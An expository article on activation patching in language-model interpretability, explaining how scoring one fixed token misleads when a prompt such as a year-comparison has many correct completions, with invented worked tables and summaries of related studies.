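# Testing localisation methods on statements with many correct answers

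## How patching locates a computation and how its effect is scored

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internals to work out how it computes its output. One basic task is localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A localisation method ranks or selects those parts. The standard method for language models is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output.

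Patching is usually scored by the probability of one correct word. If copying a state makes the correct word, such as "Paris", more likely, that state mattered. But many statements have several correct completions. In "The war lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17", any later year is correct, so a shift in the model's preference from 63 to 85 is not an error.

### What a language model computes

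A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a prediction of the next one. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities.

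Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at "in" can copy information that earlier layers stored at "Tower". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are plain feed-forward networks whose units are called neurons, transform the vector at each position separately. The model converts the final state of the stream at the last position into logits.

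The model adds up the outputs of its attention heads and MLP layers, so a researcher can overwrite one output and let the rest of the model run. A component is any part that can be overwritten this way, down to a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that someone claims carries out a task.

### One patch, step by step

The Eiffel Tower example comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. It takes three runs.

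1. The clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations, that is, the numbers each component outputs. The answer should be "Paris".
2. The corrupted run: give the model "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. The answer should now be "Rome".
3. The patched run: give the model "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component replace the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Every later layer computes on from there.

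If patching shifts the model's output towards "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third step for every head, or for every layer and position, shows where that information is. The two prompts have to line up token for token, or the saved activation would be inserted at the wrong position.

The components that patching finds depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by varying the Colosseum prompt. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation finds the parts that store the language. Pairing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" finds the parts that select which attribute to recall. Patching does not find components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as one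 that only registers that a place name should follow.

The steps above move a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising moves an activation from the corrupted run (the donor) into the clean run (the recipient). Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests are not equivalent, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Suppose the output is right only when components A and B both carry clean information. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the output. If either component is enough by itself, as with redundant backup heads, denoising A restores the output and noising A does no harm.

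Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put an exact term on the gap. Write $Y$ for the output score. The noising effect of a component equals its denoising effect plus an interaction,

$$I = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}},$$

which measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. With a score of 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, $I$ is 1 for the circuit that needs both components and −1 for the redundant one. In real models the term can be large. The team ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model family that OpenAI released in 2019, by both effects and correlated the rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word's number, the correlation was 0.996. On prompts like the one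 about the war it was 0.513, and in the much larger GPT-2 XL it fell to 0.10. A list of "important heads" for such a prompt therefore means little until one knows the direction of the patch.

### The normalised effect

Raw changes in a score are hard to compare across prompts, because some prompt pairs start far apart and others close together. The usual remedy is the normalised effect:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

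Under denoising, 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Under noising, the same formula starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the patch does more damage. Some papers instead measure from the recipient, so that 0 always means no change. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, is one example. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes the normalised form, applied to the difference between two logits, as standard practice.

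The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and a small denominator can make it very large. If the clean and corrupted scores differ by 0.1 and a patch moves the score by 0.3, the effect is 3, which reflects the prompt pair more than the component. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) handles this by dropping pairs with small denominators, 27 out of 256 in one of its tests. A similar problem affects scores for whole circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extremely bad scores on individual prompts to the metric, which gets worse where the model's own behaviour is weak, rather than to a failure of the circuit.

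### Corrupting with noise, and patching single connections

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models store facts, corrupts the original prompt instead of using a second one. It adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens (the input vectors that represent "The Eiffel Tower") and leaves the other tokens alone. The noise typically has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The researcher then restores clean activations one place at a time and looks for places where the right answer comes back. Some authors use "causal tracing" for any clean-to-corrupted patching, so the term alone doesn't show which corruption a paper used.

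*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied patching to four models and found two sites in each. The early site is at the last token of the subject, mostly in MLP layers, and the late site is at the answer position, mostly in attention.

The objection to noise is that it creates inputs unlike those in the model's training data, so it may disrupt the corrupted run in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name put 0.58 of their attention on it. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Replacing that "John" with the other name kept the heads' usual attention pattern but reversed the names'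 roles. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists.

Path patching narrows the intervention in another way. An ordinary patch to a head affects everything downstream of it. In path patching, only one chosen target receives the new activation, and all other components continue to receive the old one. Suppose head A influences the output and component B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B amplifies its effect. An ordinary patch to A can change the output in either case, so it doesn't distinguish them. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output does, because it has an effect only in the second case.

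### Scores for a single right answer

All of these procedures need a score. The common ones are fixed-token scores, for which the researcher picks one correct token, sometimes with one wrong token to compare it with, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Different fixed-token scores behave quite differently on the same patch. An alternative, KL divergence, compares the whole output distribution.

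In an invented example, "Paris" and "Rome" are the only tokens with appreciable probability. The "Paris" logit is 5 higher than the "Rome" logit in the clean run and 5 lower in the corrupted run. One patch raises the difference from −5 to −2, and another raises it from −5 to +2. The normalised effects are as follows.

| Score | Patch reaching −2 | Patch reaching +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") | 0.30 | 0.70 |
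| Probability of "Paris" | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Log probability of "Paris" | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Top-1 accuracy (is "Paris" the likeliest token?) | 0 | 1 |

Probability is easy to interpret, but the same change in a logit can change it by very different amounts. A component that adds 2 to the "Paris" logit raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.88 if it starts at 0.50, but only to about 0.015 if it starts at 0.002. A map of effects measured in probability therefore exaggerates those that occur when the probability is near 0.5. The map can also show almost no effect anywhere. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) tried to trace the completion "Seattle" in six models and got a meaningful result from one, because the smaller models gave "Seattle" negligible probability even in the clean run.

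Log probability is much more sensitive to changes among unlikely tokens, but it saturates because it can rise only slightly once "Paris" is well ahead of the other tokens, as with the 0.98 in the table. Neither score can distinguish a component that favours "Paris" from one that favours city names in general if both raise the probability of "Paris".

Top-1 accuracy records only whether the right token ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it reasonable for confirming a finished circuit but misleading in a search, because it can give a score of zero to a component that produces most of the effect and full credit to one that adds the last small amount needed to rank the token first.

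The main advantage of the logit difference is that it cancels anything that raises both tokens' logits equally. It also suits the architecture, since components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when the scores disagree.

This score can give false positives of its own. In the corrupted run "Rome" is far ahead of "Paris", so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its output will lower "Rome" and look like progress towards "Paris". *Test, then Route* guards against this by counting a change from one candidate to the other only if the two together still hold at least 0.30 of the probability. The choice of wrong token also matters. With token replacement it comes from the other prompt, but with noise the researcher has to pick one.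 *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), for example, compares "Virginia" with "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33.

### The same facts under two scores

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much this can matter when the right answer is not in doubt. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and patched the MLP outputs at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time. Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model recalls facts at the last token of the subject, so the quantity of interest was the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

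With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77. Plotting only probabilities would therefore suggest that the last subject token dominates. For the same model and prompts, logit difference gives that token only a slight lead with token replacement and puts the middle tokens ahead with noise. Other window sizes gave the same ordering, and Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of score shifted the results in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The experiment does not establish which map is right, because nobody has an independent record of where the model recalls the fact. The uneven response of probability is a plausible reason for the sharper peak.

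They also found a case where probability has to fail as a measure. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the model's preference for the right name in the John-and-Mary task. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference detected it. With a harsher corruption that replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both heads.

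These results come from models from 2019 and 2021, and the most closely related later work revises other conclusions. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that suffice for recalling a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The sets averaged about six and eight layers, counting the embedding, and in over 80 per cent of cases a different set also sufficed. This undermines any search for a single site where a fact is stored, but it doesn't settle the dispute between probability and logit difference, because the test was whether the model's top answer stayed correct. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal vectors, on a task about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, and the two scores picked out nearly the same components. Scores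 can therefore agree, but whether they do has to be checked in each case, and this study did not compare probability with logit difference.

Settings other than the score can also change which circuit the method finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used a fast gradient-based approximation to patching on prompts that call for a larger number. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the method aggregated its results and what it inserted produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086, where 1 means identical.

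### One answer, a checkable set, or neither

Everything so far has assumed that a statement has one right answer, as "The capital of Canada is" does. "The Eiffel Tower is in" can be correctly completed with "Paris", "France" or "Europe", but adding "the city of" leaves only "Paris". A single answer can still span several tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values off bar charts, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a number, so that the score for 125 does not depend only on its first token.

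Other statements have a set of correct answers, called the accepted set, that a rule or a list can check. For the war that began in 1760, the rule is "any two-digit year above 60", and for "One city in France is", the list is a gazetteer. A fixed-token score counts only the designated member of this set. Researchers already patch on such prompts. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) applies causal tracing to questions with several correct answers and tracks, at each step, the probability of the answer the model is about to give. *Beyond Patching* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of all admissible years.

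Open-ended text has no set of correct answers to check an output against. Many continuations of a short story or a letter of condolence are good and many are bad, but no rule sorts them in advance, and two careful readers may disagree about a given one. Patching a model on such text still changes its output, but we lack a way to decide which changes count as restoring the behaviour.

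## Why scoring one fixed token fails when many answers are right

For the earlier prompt "The war lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17", the accepted set is every two-digit year from 61 to 99. For simplicity, suppose the model gives appreciable probability only to 05 and 55, which are wrong, and to 61, 65 and 70, which are right. In the corrupted prompt, the war begins in 1701, so an early year such as 05 is the most likely answer. A researcher tries two denoising patches, A and B, each on a different component. The invented probabilities are as follows.

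| Run | 05 | 55 | 61 | 65 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Corrupted | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Patch A | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Patch B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

A fixed-token score requires choosing one token, and the obvious choice is 65, the most probable token in the clean run. Its probability is 0.45 in that run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the normalised effect is the patch's increase over 0.10, divided by the difference of 0.35. Patch A leaves the probability of 65 at 0.10 and scores 0. Patch B raises it to 0.18 and scores 0.08/0.35, or 0.23. Based on these scores, the researcher would follow up B's component and drop A's.

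That would be a mistake, because patch A raises the total probability of the three right years from 0.20 in the corrupted run to 0.90, close to the clean run's 0.95. It restores nearly all of the model's tendency to give an end year later than the start year, but the added probability goes to 61 and 70. Patch B leaves the total at 0.20 and only moves 0.04 from each of 61 and 70 to 65.

### Validity and preference in one number

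Both errors come from the make-up of the probability of 65. Writing $S$ for the accepted set,

$$P(65) = P(S) \times P(65 \mid S).$$

$P(S)$ is the probability that the model gives a correct year, and $P(65 \mid S)$ is the share of that probability that goes to 65. The relation in the prompt, "later than 60", determines which years belong to $S$, but their ranking comes from somewhere else in the model.

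In the clean run the product is 0.95 × 0.47, and in the corrupted run it is 0.20 × 0.50. Patch A gives 0.90 × 0.11. It multiplies the probability of a right answer by 4.5 and divides the share of 65 by 4.5, so the two changes cancel. The cancellation is exact in this example, but in a real model it would usually be partial, and the effect would look too small rather than absent. Patch B gives 0.20 × 0.90, so it changes only the preference among right answers. Scoring only 65 therefore counts a shift among right answers as an effect and can miss a change in the probability of answering correctly.

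Designating a different token, or using another of the fixed-token scores, changes the results a good deal without fixing the problem.

| Score (normalised effect) | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 61 | 4.50 | −0.40 |
| Probability of 65 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Probability of 70 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Log probability of 65 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Top-1 accuracy (is 65 the likeliest token?) | 0 | 0 |
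| Logit difference, 65 minus 05 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Logit difference, 65 minus 55 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Logit difference, 61 minus 05 | 1.11 | −0.36 |

The 4.50 arises because patch A pushes 61 well past its clean probability and the denominator is only 0.10. Top-1 accuracy is zero for patch A, even though the most likely token after the patch, 61, is a right answer. Using the probability of 70 gives roughly the desired result, but only by luck, and nobody could have known in advance to pick 70 for that reason. Logit difference ranks A above B each time, but its score for A ranges from a third of the clean behaviour to more than all of it, and with 65 as the right token its score for B shows progress that B did not make.

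GPT-2 small prefers some correct years to others. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran the model on 10,000 prompts of this kind and averaged its output for each start year. Probability jumps just after the start year, then drops 15 to 20 years later, although 99 is as correct as 61. They think the length of the favoured span reflects the training data, from which the model may have learned how long the things named in the prompts, such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages, typically last. This explanation is post hoc but plausible.

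A correct favourite year combines two pieces of knowledge, that wars end after they begin and that they seldom last 40 years. A patch can restore either without the other. Changing only the start year between the prompts does not separate them, because the plausible span moves with the start year. Hanna and colleagues found a late MLP layer that mainly boosts roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which looks like a limit on duration added to the comparison. A score based on 65 credits such a layer with both the comparison and the duration limit.

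### Weak signals and missing wrong tokens

The example has three right answers, but the real prompt has 39. If the model spread a probability of 0.95 evenly over those 39 years, each would get 0.024, and no patch could lower the designated year's probability by more than that. The same limit kept the negative heads from being detected in the John-and-Mary task, where the right name started with a probability of 0.03.

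In GPT-2 small, comparing two individual years gives a much weaker signal than comparing all valid years with all invalid ones. Valid years together received 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid years on average, with a standard deviation of 19.3. The year just after the start year received only 6.0 points more than the year just before it, and the standard deviation was larger than that average, at 7.2, even though Hanna and colleagues report that the model's top answer was valid every time.

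Logit difference largely avoids this shrinkage. If a patch raises the logits of all 39 years by 2, the logit of 65 rises by 2, however small its probability. But logit difference also needs a wrong token, and here the corrupted prompt does not supply a natural one. "Paris" and "Rome" work as a pair because each is right for one landmark and wrong for the other. No two years can do this, because whichever start year the researcher chooses for the corrupted prompt, one prompt's set of right answers contains the other's. If the corrupted war starts in 1701, every right answer to the clean prompt is also right for the corrupted one, and if it starts in 1780, the reverse is true.

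*Beyond Patching* uses the year just after the start year as the right token and 01 as the wrong one, and calls this an approximation. This is the nearest real counterpart to the last row of the table above, where patch A appears to overshoot the clean run. On these prompts, every method of ranking components in Pythia-160M, a small open model, gave normalised scores outside the range from 0 to 1, some above 1.5 and some below −0.5, and so did random rankings. The paper attributes this to a small gap in logits between the clean run and the fully corrupted one, and reports no such instability in GPT-2 small. This doesn't prove that the single-token approximation was at fault, since a small model may be bad at comparing years.

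When there is no suitable wrong token, one option is to score only the right one. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) patches models on reasoning problems built from templates, where the original and altered problems sometimes have the same answer. The logit difference would then always be zero, so the paper uses the raw logit of the original answer. It compared three logit scores and found no significant difference in the information flow they revealed. That is reassuring for problems with one answer each, but for the years the earlier difficulty returns, because the logit of 65 still reflects both whether 65 is valid and how strongly the model prefers it. The raw logit also introduces a new problem, since a patch that raises every logit by the same amount changes the score without changing the model's output.

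Another remedy is to rewrite the prompt so that it has one right answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does this by adding the same list of permitted answers to both prompts of a pair, so that the correct next tokens for "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" are clearly different.

### What filtering for correct answers leaves out

Researchers usually patch only prompts that the model gets right, since there is little point in trying to locate an ability the model lacks. When a prompt has one designated answer, the model counts as right if its top token matches that answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) still measures recall this way in its patching experiments. It ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, and accepts a fragment of the answer if one string is a prefix of the other, but a different answer that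 is also true would be marked wrong.

Suppose a dataset records that a war ran from 1760 to 1763, and a filter keeps only the prompts where the model completes the end year with 63. A model that answers 65 fails the filter, although 65 is also a valid completion. The remaining prompts are those where the model has memorised the date or its usual guess matches the record. Patching these prompts may locate the components that recall famous dates, and the researcher would report them as the mechanism for comparing years.

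Even a filter that accepts any listed answer can discard most of the data. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the cases where all three answers appeared in its lists of accepted answers.

| Subject of the question | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
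|---|---|---|
| Country (cities) | 122 of 168 (72.6%) | 116 of 168 (69.0%) |
| Artist (songs) | 261 of 2,077 (12.6%) | 206 of 2,077 (9.9%) |
| Actor (films) | 1,285 of 8,790 (14.6%) | 965 of 8,790 (11.0%) |

The paper suggests three reasons for the losses: many of the artists and actors are obscure, the lists are older than the models' knowledge, and the matching is strict. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counts as wrong if the list has "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Only the first reason concerns what the model knows. The old lists and strict matching exclude correct answers, and probably not at random, since newer songs and films with long titles are more likely to be excluded. The mechanism the paper describes may well hold for the excluded cases too, but the tenth of the artists that remain are weak evidence for that.

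### Facts with several objects

Many ordinary facts have several right answers. A person may speak several languages, and "originally from" can be followed by a town, a county or a country.

Work on factual recall often excludes these cases. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its parameter count. In their setup, each pair of subject and relation has exactly one answer, and a footnote gives cities in France as an example of an excluded case. This restriction matters to the result because they define perfect accuracy as the model's top token matching the one true answer.

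Datasets for causal tracing tend to store one object per prompt even where the wording allows more. The best known is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to benchmark methods for editing the facts stored in a model. They also drew their tracing conclusions about GPT-2 XL from the 1,209 prompts that the model completed with the stored object. Some of these prompts have the form "In [place], the language spoken is a mixture of". A correct completion would name at least two languages, but the stored answer is a single word such as "English" or "German".

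Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined all 1,209 prompts and found that adding noise to the subject made the stored answer more likely for 22 of them, including the language-mixture prompts. The words "a mixture of" apparently suggest "English" even without the name of the place. Tracing makes little sense on such a prompt, because the noise has not lowered the probability that a patch is meant to restore. The denominator of the normalised effect is also negative, so a patch that raises the probability of "English" gets a negative score.

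Scoring only one designated object can also miss what a traced state contains. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of", and measured how much restoring each state brought back the one object the model had originally given. In GPT-2 XL the effect was concentrated at the relation's last token, averaging 2.23 per cent across layers, against 0.06 per cent or less at every other position. They then projected the states at that token onto the vocabulary and compared the 50 highest-ranked words in each layer with a list of 200 attributes that suit the relation. The share of matches rose from the first layer to about the 36th of 48.

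The position that matters most for one object also carries many other words that fit the relation but not necessarily the subject. For example, "France" fits "is a citizen of" whether or not the person is French. These words form a wider group than the set of accepted answers. The probability of a single object does not show whether a restored state supplied the particular country or only made countries in general more likely.

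The list questions in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* show the same ambiguity between answers that are all true. At each step, the models' MLP layers raise the logits of all three answers, including any already given, and late layers then lower the logits of those already given. After "1. Beijing 2.", the model promotes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, and suppressing Beijing helps Shanghai to come next. Causal tracing measured only the probability of the next answer. Restoring states recovered up to about 0.55 of probability, whether the noise was on the subject or on the earlier answers.

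These results show that both the country and the earlier answers in the prompt matter. But since damaging either one lowers the probability of Shanghai, they don't show that the country drives the recall of cities while the earlier answers prevent repetition. To separate these two roles, the researchers needed further methods that follow the logits of every answer, used and unused. With these methods, they also found that MLP layers use the earlier answers to recall new ones as well as to avoid repeats, which two separate roles would not have predicted.

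### Recall, heuristics and guesswork traced separately

A correct top token can also come from different processes. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues found that a model could answer 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts from such cues. The cue was usually the wording of the prompt, and in most other cases it was a person's name. They estimate that only about 478 of the prompts are likely to involve recall of the fact itself.

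They therefore built new datasets that keep the cases apart, and traced 1,000 examples of each kind in GPT-2 XL.

- **Exact recall.** The subject is well known, judging by Wikipedia page views, the answer is correct, and it appears among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. No filter finds a cue in the name or the wording.
- **Heuristics.** The subject is invented, so the model cannot have stored anything about it, but its answer is just as consistent across paraphrases, and a cue explains it. GPT-2 XL makes "Hirashima Hideyoshi" a citizen of Japan, for example.
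- **Guesswork.** The subject is obscure, and the answer is of the right type but appears for only one paraphrase.
- **Generic text.** The prompt is part of a Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or a number.

Only exact recall produced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the last prompt token mattered most. For heuristics, no position stood out. Results for two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

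When the researchers then traced a mixture of recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the peak came back. The average alone suggests that the model retrieves facts at the last subject token, although about two thirds of the prompts gave no such result on their own. This is partly because a fixed token's probability gives more weight to confident predictions, and recalled facts tend to have higher probabilities. Dividing each effect by the drop that the noise caused weakened the peak but did not remove it.

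The separation is imperfect, as Saynova and colleagues concede that their filters for heuristics miss some cases. They also found that, within the same category, low-probability predictions gave different maps from high-probability ones, with larger effects at the last token.

That second limit matters for facts with several right answers, because each one gets a low probability. A model might know ten French cities and name a different one for each paraphrase. No city would appear in the top three often enough to pass the confidence test, so the procedure would class the model's knowledge as guesswork. The study mostly avoids this problem by using relations such as birthplace and citizenship, but one of its guesswork examples completes "Haydn Bendall is originally from" with "England", where the stored answer is "Essex".

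### When a fixed token is good enough

Scoring a fixed token still works for tasks that have one right answer by construction. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* changes the height of a bar and compares the old value with the new one. Each value is right for exactly one version of the chart, so a set of accepted answers would add nothing.

A fixed token can also work when several answers are right, provided its share of the accepted probability is the same in every run. If this held for 65, its probability would be a constant multiple of $P(S)$, and the normalised effects of the two would be identical. The share can be small, although noise then becomes a problem. It stays roughly constant when one answer dominates the accepted set in the clean run and under every patch. An answer that dominates in the clean run may not do so after patching, but recording the designated token's share in each patched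 run as well is an easy way to check. In the invented example, the share goes from 0.50 to 0.11 under patch A and to 0.90 under patch B, changes large enough to make the fixed token unreliable.

Averaging over many prompts would remove the problem if patches shifted probability between correct answers at random, towards 65 on one prompt and 61 on the next. The drop after 15 to 20 years suggests that the shifts aren't random, at least in GPT-2 small. A component that shortens or lengthens the plausible duration would move the most likely year in the same direction across prompts, and averaging would make its effect look more reliable.

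A fixed token is also the right choice when the question is why the model prefers one right answer to another, for example why it outputs 65 rather than 61, or lists Shanghai before Guangzhou. The natural score is then the logit difference between the two answers. For 65 minus 61, it is 0.69 in the corrupted run, −1.61 after patch A and 2.89 after patch B, so the two components shift the model's preference between these valid years in opposite directions.

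## Recasting the comparison as a question with one right answer

A tester can avoid picking one of many correct years as the answer by asking a question with only one right answer. "The war lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17" could become "Is 1765 > 1760? Answer:", to which only "Yes" is right. Or the prompt could offer two years, 1755 and 1765, and ask which is later than 1760. The tester chooses the question before designing the corrupted prompts and the score, because both depend on it.

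The yes/no question has only one right answer, so a patch cannot shift probability between right answers, and the probabilities the model assigns to different war lengths no longer matter. It also provides a wrong token to compare against, which the open prompt lacks. Swapping the numbers in "Is 1765 > 1760?" changes the right answer from "Yes" to "No", so the logit difference between the two words is well defined.

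### "Is 1923 > 1987?" in six models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a student workshop paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used prompts of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They preferred these to the war prompt because they wanted to find a circuit that computes a true-or-false value rather than one that continues a pattern in the text. They ran 1,000 random prompts and counted a model as correct when it gave the right answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the wrong one. All six models they selected scored at least 98 per cent.

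For patching, they used a clean prompt whose answer is "Yes" and swapped its two numbers to get a corrupted prompt whose answer is "No". They describe their score as a normalised logit difference between the right and the wrong token, but their formula uses the logit of only one token. If they applied the formula as written, the score lacks the main advantage of a logit difference.

In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers of 16 heads, the two heads with the largest effects at the last token were head 5 (0.37) and head 7 (0.20), both in layer 24. The next largest effect was 0.07. The same two heads had the largest effects for both two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

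The team then looked for the direction along which each head's output varies most, and found that it separated the clean prompts from the corrupted ones. In a steering test, they added multiples of this direction to the head's output. The log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" changed roughly in proportion to the amount added, and the model's answer often flipped. This shows that the direction influences the answer, but a direction that only made "Yes" more likely, with no connection to the numbers, would produce the same result.

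Bhardia and colleagues also argue that the two heads create the comparison signal rather than merely pass it on. As evidence, they report that the two main directions of variation in the residual stream do not separate the prompts at the input to layer 24 but do at the input to layer 25. This evidence is fairly weak, because a signal stored along a less prominent direction would not show up. Path patching also showed that head 12 in layer 20 feeds both heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10, so some relevant information is present earlier. That information could be the digits themselves or a partly finished comparison.

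After layer 24 the circuit appears to divide. Head 5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 7 to a different neuron that promotes "No". Completing the war prompt requires neither word, so this part of the circuit is probably specific to the question format.

The picture varied across the six models:

| Model | Accuracy | Largest head effect | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
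| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.1% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 99.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, clean and corrupted prompts became separable only after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama, they were separable by layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15. In Gemma, partial separation began around layer 18, well before the strongest head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The head effects support this for Gemma but less so for Llama, whose strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models. The team did not trace connections between heads in Llama or Gemma, so it has no circuit from either model to compare with Qwen's.

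### Telling a check from a verdict

On these prompts, a head that carries "the first number is larger" looks the same as a head that carries "answer Yes", because the two always coincide. A question with two conditions can separate them. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, a price and told it to say yes only if the price lay between two bounds. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the gap between the bounds from 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because the model made errors when the gap was narrower or wider.

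They wrote down four candidate algorithms, each with its own intermediate variables, and tested whether Alpaca's activations contained those variables. An ordinary patch is too coarse for this, since one activation vector can hold several variables spread over the same neurons. Distributed alignment search instead learns which directions in the vector hold a given variable and swaps only those. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are the learned directions, at right angles and of unit length, the new activation is

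$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{recipient}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{donor}}.$$

For each pair of prompts, the candidate algorithm predicts what the model should answer after the swap. Training adjusts the directions to make the model's answers match these predictions as often as possible, and the score is the rate of agreement. Wu and colleagues used a version that also learns how many directions each variable needs.

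Suppose the recipient prompt has a price of 4.00 and a range of 2.00 to 6.00, so the answer is "Yes". The donor prompt has a price of 7.00 and a range of 1.00 to 5.00, so the answer is "No" because the price is too high. In both prompts the price is above the lower bound, so swapping only the variable "above the lower bound" should leave the recipient's answer at "Yes". If the swapped directions held the donor's answer instead, the recipient's answer would change to "No".

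| Candidate variable | Best agreement | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price above the lower bound, and price below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

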